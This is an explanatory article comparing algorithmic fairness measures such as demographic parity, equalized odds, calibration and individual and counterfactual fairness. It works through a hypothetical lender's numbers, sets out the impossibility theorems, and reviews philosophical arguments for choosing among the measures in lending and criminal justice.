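# How to choose a fairness measure for an algorithm: criminal justice, lending and marketing compared

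## What are the main fairness measures, and why must someone choose?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated scores and decisions treat groups of people equally, and in what sense. Banks use such scores to decide who gets a loan, courts to estimate who may reoffend, and advertisers to pick an audience. A fairness measure checks the results, usually by comparing a rate across groups, such as women and men. The rate should be the same or nearly the same for each group. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, found more than twenty notions of fairness that researchers had proposed within a few years, and no clear agreement on which to apply where.

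An algorithm often passes one fairness measure and fails another on the same data, so someone has to choose which to use. People often claim that the choice is straightforward in criminal justice and finance, where discrimination law has a long history, but unsettled in newer uses such as marketing. Testing that claim requires some terms and a little arithmetic, most of which can be explained using an imaginary lender.

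### One lender and two groups

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law or a policy restricts differences in treatment. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, compared with 40 in group B, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. The lender cannot see who will repay, so it uses a score that estimates each applicant's probability of repayment and approves everyone who scores above a cut-off.

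In group A, the lender approves 58 people, of whom 48 repay (true positives) and 10 default (false positives). It refuses 42, of whom 12 would have repaid (false negatives) and 30 would have defaulted (true negatives). "Positive" refers only to the prediction. A positive prediction is good news for a loan applicant, but a defendant whom a court's tool predicts will reoffend may be detained. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but this example assumes those outcomes are known.

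Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) write in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that deleting the protected attribute from the data is an ineffective way to make a model fair, because the model can usually predict the attribute from other features, alone or in combination. The lender therefore has to look at results to judge whether its model is fair.

### Measures that compare groups

Most group fairness measures compare one rate between groups, and they differ mainly in which people the rate covers. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) sorts them by whether they compare all applicants, only those with the same actual outcome, or only those who received the same decision. In the formulas below, P(approved | A) is the share of group A's applicants whom the lender approves.

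Demographic parity compares all applicants. It holds when the lender selects each group at the same rate:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires that groups be selected at equal rates. The adverse impact ratio expresses the comparison as one group's selection rate divided by the other's. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Second, when the groups default at different rates, it rules out lending decisions based on even perfect predictions of default. A softer version, conditional statistical parity, compares only applicants who are alike in some respect considered legitimate, such as credit history.

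Equalized odds compares people with the same actual outcome. It consists of two equalities:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

The first line requires the true positive rate (TPR) to be the same in each group. In group A, it is 48 of 60, or 80%. The second line requires the same of the false positive rate (FPR), which is 10 of 40, or 25%, in group A. Equalized odds is also called error-rate balance or separation. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. It places no condition on people who would default. A perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies both equalized odds and equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues consider a large advantage over demographic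 parity.

Predictive parity compares people who received the same decision. It holds when the same share of the approved applicants repays in each group:

P(repays | approved, A) = P(repays | approved, B)

This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision. In group A it is 48 of 58, or 82.8%.

Calibration within groups looks similar, and people often confuse the two. It concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a cut-off, and holds when a given score s corresponds to the same observed frequency of repayment in every group:

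P(repays | score = s, A) = P(repays | score = s, B), for every value of s

Many authors add that the frequency should equal the score, so that of the people scored at 80%, 80% repay. A score can meet this standard exactly and still fail predictive parity. Suppose a second score for the same 200 applicants has only three values, 80%, 60% and 20%. Group A has 60 people at 80%, 10 at 60% and 30 at 20%, while group B has 10, 35 and 55 at the same scores. The score is exactly right in both groups, so 48 of the 60 people in A at 80% repay, as do 8 of the 10 in B. If the lender approves everyone above 50%, it approves 70 people in A, of whom 54 repay, a precision of 77.1%. In B it approves 45, of whom 29 repay, a precision of 64.4%. Precision is higher in A because most of the people approved there scored 80%, while most of those approved in B scored 60%.

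Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, pointed out this gap between the two measures. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, stress that it exists even when the scores are the true probabilities. By contrast, if a score satisfies equalized odds at every level, any cut-off on that score satisfies it too. Benger and Ligett also define "predictive parity" more strictly than most. They require groups to have equal false omission rates (the share of refused people who would have repaid) as well as equal precision. Unless stated otherwise, predictive parity below means equal precision among the selected.

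### Three cut-offs for group B

Using the original score and leaving group A as it is, the lender can still choose how far down the list to go in group B. The table shows three possible cutoffs for group B, each of which equalizes a different measure between the groups.

| | Group A, 58 approved | Group B, 47 approved | Group B, 29 approved | Group B, 58 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repay | 48 | 32 | 24 | 35 |
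| Approved and default | 10 | 15 | 5 | 23 |
| Approval rate | 58% | 47% | 29% | 58% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 60% | 87.5% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% | 8.3% | 38.3% |
| Precision | 82.8% | 68.1% | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| Holds between A and B | | Equalized odds | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |

With 47 approvals, an applicant's chance of a loan depends on whether he or she would repay and, given that, no longer on the group. But nearly a third of the approved borrowers in B default, against about a sixth in A, and B's approval rate is 11 points lower. (The adverse impact ratio is 47/58, or 0.81, just above the four-fifths mark that US employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb.)

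If the lender approves 29 applicants from B, loans to B are exactly as safe as loans to A. But the lender then turns away 16 of B's 40 creditworthy applicants, or 40%, compared with 20% of A's. The adverse impact ratio drops to 0.5. Predictive parity in Benger and Ligett's strict sense also fails, because 28.6% of the people refused in A would have repaid, compared with only 22.5% of those refused in B.

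With 58 approvals, the groups get equal numbers of loans, and 23 of group B's borrowers default. Whether this is generous to group B depends on how defaulting affects those borrowers.

In group B, 29 applicants fall between the strictest and the loosest of these cut-offs. Of these, 11 would repay and 18 would not. The choice among the three measures determines which of them get loans.

### Why no cut-off satisfies everything

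A cleverer cut-off would not help, and Chouldechova gave the short reason while examining the dispute over COMPAS, a reoffending score used in US courts. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. Of the pN people who would repay, the lender approves TPR × pN. Of the (1−p)N who would default, it approves FPR × (1−p)N. Among the approved, the number of defaulters per repayer is (1−PPV)/PPV, simply because PPV is the repaying share. Hence

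[FPR × (1−p)] / [TPR × p] = (1−PPV) / PPV

and, rearranged,

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 10/48 × 0.8 = 0.25, as it should be. For group B, it is 0.667 × 15/32 × 0.8 = 0.25 with 47 approvals and 0.667 × 5/24 × 0.6 = 0.083 with 29 approvals.

The lender cannot change the factor p/(1−p), which is 1.5 in group A and 0.667 in group B. If precision and the true positive rate are both equal across the groups, the false positive rate in A must therefore be 2.25 times the rate in B. For example, if the lender bought a much better score for group B and matched A's 82.8% precision and 80% true positive rate, the false positive rate would be 11.1% in B and 25% in A. All three rates can be equal only in the degenerate cases where the lender approves nobody who would repay or nobody who would default.

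Even a small difference in base rates can make fairness measures conflict. Verma and Rubin trained a standard classifier on the German Credit Dataset, a widely used set of 1,000 loan applicants, and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. Precision was 73% for men and 74% for women, and the true positive rate was 86% for both, so the classifier passed predictive parity and equal opportunity. But its false positive rate, the share of bad risks given a good rating, was 70% for men and 55% for women, so it failed equalized odds. It also failed demographic parity, giving good ratings to 81% of men and 75% of women. By the identity, these figures imply base rates of roughly 69% for men and 65% for women. With almost equal precision, a difference of about four points in base rates accompanied a 15-point difference in false positive rates.

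Other pairs of measures conflict for similar reasons. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If TPR and FPR are each the same in both groups, the approval rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). Here that is 0.2 × 0.55, or 11 percentage points, the difference between 58% and 47%. So when base rates differ, demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if TPR equals FPR, which means the lender's decisions are no better than random.

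Demographic parity and predictive parity are a partial exception. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that both can hold at once for yes/no decisions. In the example, the lender could achieve this by keeping the 29 approvals in B and lending to half of its 58 good prospects in A, chosen by lot. Each group would then have 29 approvals, of which 24 repay. But the lender would be refusing 24 more people in A who would have repaid, without benefiting anyone in B.

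### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes/no decisions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a counterpart for the scores themselves, using three conditions. First, the score must be calibrated within each group, so that among people given a particular score, the share who have the predicted outcome equals that score. Second, people who have the outcome must receive the same average score in both groups. Third, the same must hold for people who do not have it. The last two conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores.

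The theorem is that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, meaning the available data leave no doubt about anyone's outcome.

The proof fits in two lines of school algebra. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay. Let x be the average score of those who default and y the average score of those who repay, both the same in A and B by assumption. Then

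Group A: 40x + 60y = 60

Group B: 60x + 40y = 40

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0% and every repayer scores 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many scores could meet the conditions, including an uninformative one that gives everyone the base rate.

The three-valued score above illustrates the usual case. It is perfectly calibrated, yet people who repay have an average score of 0.72 in group A and 0.53 in group B, while people who default average 0.42 in group A and 0.31 in group B. The same constraint applies however the scores are produced. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a panel of experienced loan officers who gave probabilities would face it too.

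*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows how these measures conflict for scores when base rates differ between groups. A score that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds at every level carries no information about the outcome. Only a perfect score satisfies both equalized odds and calibration. No score satisfies both demographic parity and calibration, because a calibrated score's average in each group must equal that group's base rate, for example 60% in one and 40% in the other. The paper traces the conflict to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and found that they could not all hold at once.

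### How much does "nearly equal" help?

Hardly anyone insists on exact equality, so the practical weight of these theorems depends on what happens when the lender allows some slack. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if the three conditions hold approximately, then either the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola give an exact version. For a calibrated score, in either group,

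(gap in base rates) × (1 − y + x) = a weighted average of the two gaps in average score

where one gap is between A's and B's repayers and the other between their defaulters. Say the lender tolerates five points on each. With base rates 20 points apart, 1 − y + x can be at most 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. Repayers must then score at least 75 points above defaulters on average. The three-valued score manages 30 points in group A and about 22 in group B. It is nowhere near good enough, and a tolerance of five points does little for this lender. If the base rates were only three points apart, the same tolerance would impose no limit at all.

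Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more hopeful. For yes/no decisions, they counted the combinations of precision, false positive rate and false negative rate, in whole percentages, that keep both groups within a tolerance. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With five points, plenty of combinations remained if the base rates were less than 20 points apart. They then tested five real datasets to see whether, for selections of different sizes, some set of people met the three conditions without any loss of precision. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates for men and women differed by 3.3 points, such a set existed at every size. For diabetes risk in Bangladesh, where the sexes differed by 45 points, one existed only when 5 to 10% of people were selected. No such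 set existed at any size for the German-language exam in Ukraine, where rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points, or for the Ukrainian-language exam, where girls and boys differed by only 6.4 points.

This result has two limitations. The search on real data used the known outcomes, so it showed that a suitable set of people exists, which is much weaker than showing that a trained model could find them in advance. A tolerance in percentage points is also lenient when few people are selected. If the lender has money for 20 loans, it might approve 12 people in A, of whom 10 repay, and 8 in B, of whom 7 repay. True positive rates are then 16.7% and 17.5%, false positive rates 5% and 1.7%, and precision 83.3% and 87.5%. The groups are within five points of each other on every measure, but a future defaulter in A is three times as likely to get a loan as one in B. Still, Bell and colleagues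 are right that a practitioner can't judge how bad the conflict is from the theorems alone. It depends on the base rates, the number of places and the quality of the score, and a lender can check the first two before building a model.

The theorems also assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead models people who may respond to the decision rule, for example by taking more care to repay when repayment earns them more. Base rates can then change, and a designer can construct rules that satisfy both error-rate balance and predictive parity, even when the groups differ substantially in their costs and in how well the data reveal their behaviour. The paper proves only that such rules exist in its model, and a lender who wanted to use one would need to know how applicants in each group react to its policy.

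A longer checklist does not settle the matter either. The main theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola is that no finite list of comparisons of this kind can rule out every difference between two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will come out unequal. The theorem rests on a strict standard, under which any difference in the data counts as potential unfairness, and few people would accept that standard without qualification. Anyone who rejects it has to decide which differences matter, and the theorem offers no basis for that decision.

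### Measures that start from the individual

Everything so far compares averages, and a person with a grievance is not an average. Individual fairness is the principle that people who are similar for the purpose at hand should receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a formula. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people x and y, a number from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. Let Mx and My be the decisions they receive, expressed as probabilities, and let D be the distance between those. Then for every pair of people

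D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

For a yes/no decision, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If the applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other may have a 62% chance but not 55%. An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule because it gives a 100% chance to the person just above the line and 0% to the nearly identical person just below, so the framework uses lotteries. Giving everybody the same chance always satisfies the formula, so the lender looks for the most profitable assignment of chances that satisfies it. Standard optimization methods can solve this problem.

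The difficulty is defining d, because somebody has to decide how far apart two applicants are and whether, for instance, a short credit history means the same thing for a recent immigrant as for a native. Dwork and colleagues call the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They also prove that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if the two groups as a whole are close together under the metric. If most of group B is far from most of group A under d, approval rates can be very unequal even when individual fairness is fully satisfied.

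Some recent work tries to get the metric by asking people. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns it from answers to questions such as "is the first person more like the second or the third?", and allows for inconsistent answers. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) sets out an experiment in which crowdworkers see pairs of similar defendants with very different risk scores and judge whether the difference is fair. Comparing judgments across sets of features is meant to show whether a trait such as race belongs in the metric. Both approaches make the metric easier to get, but they also make it depend on who is asked.

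Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, compares each person with an imagined version of that same person. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed too. In symbols, for a person with features x in group a, and for any other group a′,

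P(Ŷ under a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ under a′ = y | x, a)

where Ŷ is the prediction and y any value it can take. Both sides condition on the same real person; only the imagined group differs.

Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, which is a diagram of which traits influence which, with an equation for each arrow. The calculation infers the person's unobserved background factors from the known data, switches the group, and recomputes everything the group affects. Kusner and colleagues illustrate it with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car colour alone charges that race more without justification, even though it doesn't use race in its pricing. With a simple linear model, including race as an input removes the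 unfairness, because the model can then separate a preference for red cars linked to race from one linked to aggressive driving.

Counterfactual fairness can conflict with equalized odds. Suppose prejudiced employers keep members of group B out of work, and unemployment leads some of them to default. A lender that correctly predicts every default satisfies equalized odds but fails counterfactual fairness, because those applicants would have repaid had they belonged to group A. The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only information that group membership does not influence. Kusner and colleagues argue that this makes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant, because the lender no longer tries to predict the actual outcome but a version of it with the influence of group membership removed. The lender still bears the cost of the actual defaults.

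A verdict on counterfactual fairness depends on the causal diagram, which data alone can rarely determine. Kusner and colleagues themselves describe the equations as a strong assumption. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) observes that practitioners are rarely sure of the complete diagram. It proposes that they list only the constraints they are willing to defend, such as which arrows must exist and which cannot, then run the audit on many diagrams that satisfy those constraints and report how reliable the result is.

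## What moral reasons favour one measure over another?

The lender in the previous section has three possible cut-offs for group B, each of which satisfies a different measure. The lender cannot choose between them by arithmetic alone and needs a further premise, for instance about how far to trust the data or how much harm a wrong decision does. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such premises, and much of the disagreement about measures is about which of these premises are true.

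### Can the records be trusted?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, start from the gap between what decision-makers want to know and what they can record. A university may want applicants with perseverance but have only a questionnaire score, and an employer may want to know how well someone understands the job but have only their years of experience. Because nobody can observe these traits directly, any claim to have treated people fairly rests on an assumption about how the records relate to the traits.

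Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the records reflect real differences between people, apart from small errors. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant traits, so a large gap between them in the records is a distortion.

Each assumption supports a different measure. If the records are accurate, people who look similar in the data really are similar, and a rule that treats similar records similarly achieves individual fairness. If the groups are really equal but the records make them look different, a rule that gives them equal outcomes, as demographic parity requires, corrects the distortion. Friedler and colleagues prove a version of both guarantees. They also show that when demographic parity is imposed on groups wrongly believed to be equal, the better qualified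 group gets worse decisions than its members' traits warrant. Individual fairness, in turn, carries any distortion in the records into the decisions.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, but the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40% of each group reoffends, and the police catch half the reoffenders in one group and three-quarters in the other. Recorded reoffending is then 20% and 30%. A score could be perfectly calibrated to these records and still show a difference in behaviour that does not exist. Equalized odds and predictive parity have the same weakness, because they also compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Demographic parity does not use the outcome, which is a large part of its appeal to people who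 distrust the records.

The two assumptions do not cover every case because, as Friedler and colleagues acknowledge, groups may really differ while the records exaggerate the difference. Neither guarantee applies then, and the lender would need to estimate the distortion, which it can't do from the same records.

"We're all equal" can also be a policy. A university might accept that applicants from poor neighbourhoods are less well prepared and decide not to hold it against them. The mathematics is the same, but the policy needs a different defence. Evidence about biased tests no longer matters much, and the university has to explain why applicants should not bear this particular disadvantage.

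### What are people responsible for?

Political philosophers discuss this question in terms of equality of opportunity. Luck egalitarians, for example, hold that inequalities are just only if they result from people's choices, not luck. Lee, Floridi and Singh (2021) report in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* that Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to algorithms by separating features that reflect a person's effort from those that reflect circumstances. On this view, only effort should lead to different outcomes.

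Different views about responsibility favour different measures. Suppose that people who have made the same effort should have the same chance of a loan, whichever group they belong to. Someone who thinks the whole difference in repayment between groups A and B is due to circumstances should then favour demographic parity. Someone who thinks people are responsible for their credit history, but for nothing else in the file, should favour conditional statistical parity. Someone who thinks people are responsible for whether they repay should favour equalized odds, which compares applicants who would repay with each other, and does the same for those who would default. Predictive parity and calibration are harder to justify in this way. They compare people who received the same decision or score, so justifying them would mean treating the lender's own estimate as a measure of what an applicant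 deserves.

Effort is hard to separate from circumstances. Lee and colleagues point out that people do not fully control their income or education, yet a lender can hardly ignore either. A good payment history may reflect discipline, but it also reflects how employers have treated the applicant. Lee and colleagues also cite the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who warns that holding people responsible for their choices makes sense only if they chose under equal conditions, and that otherwise it becomes a hasty way to blame the "undeserving poor".

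Loi and Christen (2021) tried to avoid relying on a single moral theory by scoring each candidate algorithm on six moral principles, including utilitarianism, egalitarianism and several objections to discrimination. They weight the scores by how likely each principle is to be true. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, objects that there is no principled way to set either the scores or the weights. A bank that can't decide between false positives and false negatives probably won't find it easier to estimate how likely utilitarianism is to be true.

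### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to rule out measures rather than rank them. If a perfectly fair algorithm can fail a measure, fairness does not require satisfying it. The fairness of real algorithms is too controversial for this test, so Hedden constructs a hypothetical algorithm.

Hedden imagines a group of people who each get a coin at random and are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads by using the number on the label as the person's score and predicting heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that the algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

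Now suppose room A happens to contain 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, ten people in each room get heads. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not apply. Even so, the rooms differ on ten of the eleven measures Hedden considers:

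| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that come true (precision) | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that come true | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
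| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The differences arise because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B mostly close calls. Only calibration within groups holds. No score occurs in both rooms, so this means the strict version, in which the share of heads at each score equals that score. Hedden also gives a positive reason for calibration. Without it, the same score would be evidence of different things depending on a person's group.

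Hedden admits that rooms are not like races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and the room has no effect on the coin. But one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary for fairness. He also gives a version in which chance assigns real people to the rooms and a calibrated algorithm predicts whether they will reoffend or default. Error rates can differ between the rooms even though the algorithm is unfair to no one because of their room.

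Hedden's conclusion is only about predictions, and a fair prediction can feed into an unjust decision. He also allows that failing one of the other measures may be evidence of unfairness, so a bank can't cite him as a reason to ignore a gap in its error rates. Calibration can conflict with the requirement that algorithms ignore group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that all coins in room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and all those in room B a 0.3 chance, the only calibrated method would be to score people by their room. Hedden says he would be inclined to give up the requirement in that case.

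### Replies to Hedden

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that Hedden's coin example leaves out a moral problem with real predictions, which involve judging a person by what others have done. We can find a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but we cannot repeatedly release a defendant to see how often he reoffends, so a tool such as COMPAS estimates his risk from the records of similar people. Viganò and colleagues argue that this is wrong unless something outweighs it, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Preventing serious harm might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from errors falls proportionately on different groups, and equalized odds might be the way to check that. Hedden's coins involve no such wrong, so they cannot show that equalized odds is unnecessary where the wrong exists.

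This shows only that equalized odds might be necessary. Hedden's version with real people is also harder to answer. Its scores can come from other people's records, yet nobody seems to suffer an injustice because of their room. Viganò and colleagues could reply that race matters in ways that a randomly assigned room does not. That is plausible, but the argument would then depend on the group's history, and much less on the source of the probabilities.

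Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges a common argument for calibration, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and the same score can imply a different chance of repaying in each. Suppose 80% of the people with a certain score repay in both racial groups A and B, but in each group the figure is 90% for women and 70% for men. A woman in A with that score has an 80% chance of repaying when judged as a member of A and a 90% chance when judged as a woman. This is the reference class problem from probability theory, and calibration by race does not solve it. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, since for any other predictor one can define a group made up of the people it got wrong.

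Hu argues that the problem affects any other group statistic that people use to support a claim about fairness to an individual. A lender may still have good reason to check calibration by race and not by shoe size. But that reason has to come from what race means in society, because the score "means the same thing" only relative to the groups the lender chose to check.

Others question whether fairness requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* (Lippert-Rasmussen) argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. If Spanning captures what matters about calibration,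 the impossibility theorems are less troubling than they seem.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman suggests looking at the ratio of a group's false positive rate to its false negative rate. As Hedden explains the idea, fairness requires giving the two kinds of error the same relative weight in every group. It would be unfair to err on the side of caution with one group and on the side of leniency with another.

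An unequal ratio is a reason to look for unequal treatment, but it does not prove it. The figures that the news organisation ProPublica published on COMPAS in 2016 show why comparing ratios is attractive. Among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a higher-risk label. Among those who were rearrested, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a lower-risk label. The ratio of the first error rate to the second is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which looks like caution towards one group and leniency towards the other. But in Hedden's rooms the ratios are 3 and 1, even though the algorithm uses the same cut-off for everyone. According to Hedden, Hellman herself regards an unequal ratio as potential evidence of unfairness and does not think fairness requires equal ratios.

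Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, note that ProPublica gave no clear argument for why unequal error rates should count as discriminatory. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that in themselves they are not unfair. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any decision under uncertainty exposes people to a risk of error, and a fair procedure gives that risk its proper weight.
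2. How much weight each kind of error gets determines the cut-off.
3. If errors are equally costly for members of both groups, both should face the same cut-off.
4. When base rates differ, equalizing false positive rates requires different cut-offs, whatever the errors cost.
5. So unequal false positive rates are not in themselves a reason of fairness to change the cut-offs.

Costs determine the cut-off for approving a loan. If a repaid loan is worth 1, a default costs 4 and a refusal is worth 0, then approving someone with a probability p of repaying is worth p − 4(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is above 80%. If defaults cost less, the cut-off falls.

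The same reasoning supports calibration. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, and a judge detains everyone who scores 8 or more. A black defendant with a score of 8 then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant with the same score. The effect is the same as openly setting a lower bar for detaining black defendants.

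Long illustrates the fourth step with a teacher who marks papers from two class sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher uses one rubric for both, and in each section 20% of the papers that get a B deserved an A. As a result, 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in Section 1 (10%) get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). A student in Section 2 with a mistaken B complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section. He has a good complaint about the mistake, but his section did not cause it, since the teacher would have applied the same rubric to his paper in Section 1.

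Equalizing error rates can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Long imagines a programme that gives cash to defendants who are likely to be rearrested. Black defendants in the Florida data had a higher rearrest rate, so equalizing false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for giving them the money.

Long overstates his case when he says that, with a calibrated score and a single cut-off, the group with the higher base rate will always have the higher false positive rate. Hedden's rooms show that this is only a tendency. If four more people with 0.75 coins join room A, and three of them get heads, its base rate rises to 13 in 24, above room B's, but its false positive rate is 4 in 11, still below room B's. This barely weakens Long's conclusion. If anything, it gives another reason why a gap in error rates may have nothing to do with how a decision-maker treats the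 groups.

The two sides disagree largely about which people to compare. Long compares people who looked equally risky at the time of the decision, while defenders of equal error rates compare people who turned out the same, such as defendants who would not have reoffended. A judge can act only on what is known at the time, which favours Long's comparison. But that comparison is only as reliable as the evidence behind the score, and Long agrees that arrest records can be deeply biased. He also accepts that detention may do more harm to black defendants and their communities. In his view, that greater harm could justify a higher risk threshold for detaining them, regardless of the false positive rates.

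### Do individual and group fairness really conflict?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that group and individual fairness are not rival principles, though some cases make them look that way. For example, an employer might adjust its hiring model so that women are more likely to get interviews, and a man might then complain that women with almost the same qualifications got an interview and he didn't.

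His argument depends on the similarity metric that individual fairness requires. To decide that exam scores count and an applicant's first language does not, one needs a view about which advantages people deserve to benefit from. The same view motivates group measures, so the two kinds of measure can express the same principle.

For example, a college admissions panel might conclude that adversity lowers group A's scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It could respond by imposing demographic parity, or it could keep individual fairness and treat a score of 1500 from group A as equivalent to 1600 from group B. The second option makes the groups more similar under the metric, which brings their admission rates closer. If the panel instead thought the gap came from free choices, it would have no reason to make either correction. Friedler and colleagues tie each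 measure to a different assumption about the world, whereas Binns argues that a designer can build either assumption into either kind of measure.

Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness respects people as individuals in a way that group fairness does not. An individually fair model still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Justice in the particular case, which Binns traces to Aristotle, would require someone to consider what makes an applicant different from the others, including facts missing from the model's data.

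Binns is persuasive about principles, but agreeing on the principle does not remove every conflict in practice. Because the 100 points are an average, the adjustment overcompensates applicants in group A who went to excellent schools and misses those in group B who had no help at all. It may also leave admission rates unequal. If scores are more spread out in group B, more of its applicants will score above a high cutoff even after the adjustment, and the panel must then choose between its metric and equal rates. A metric based on each applicant's own circumstances would do better, but the panel rarely has the information it requires. Binns concedes that even agreeing on assumptions about whole groups is difficult, and that people could rightly challenge them.

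### Buijsman's ranking based on Rawls

Buijsman tries to derive priorities among measures from the theory of the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that a just society first guarantees equal basic liberties, then fair equality of opportunity, which means that people's social background should not affect their prospects of reaching desirable positions. He accepted remaining social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the worst-off, a condition called the difference principle.

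For decisions about access to positions, such as hiring and education, Buijsman recommends demographic parity, usually in its conditional form. Counterfactual fairness would fit Rawls's idea more directly, but it needs reliable causal models, which are rarely available. For all other decisions he applies the difference principle, under which the decision-maker should find out which kind of error most harms the worst-off and focus on the measure that tracks it. He thinks this is the false positive rate in lending, because default harms borrowers so much. In cancer diagnosis it is probably the false negative rate, as long as doctors run further tests before starting treatment.

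Buijsman's main example is a simulation by Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), who retrained a mortgage model to reduce racial bias. Approvals of black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000. But the overall false positive rate rose by 362%, and Buijsman suspects that many of the new borrowers would have ended up in debt. However, US mortgage application data generally records whether a lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. If that was true here, a "false positive" was someone whom a lender had refused, and the figure is weak evidence about defaults. The general worry is still reasonable. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases in which constraints meant to make a system fairer leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

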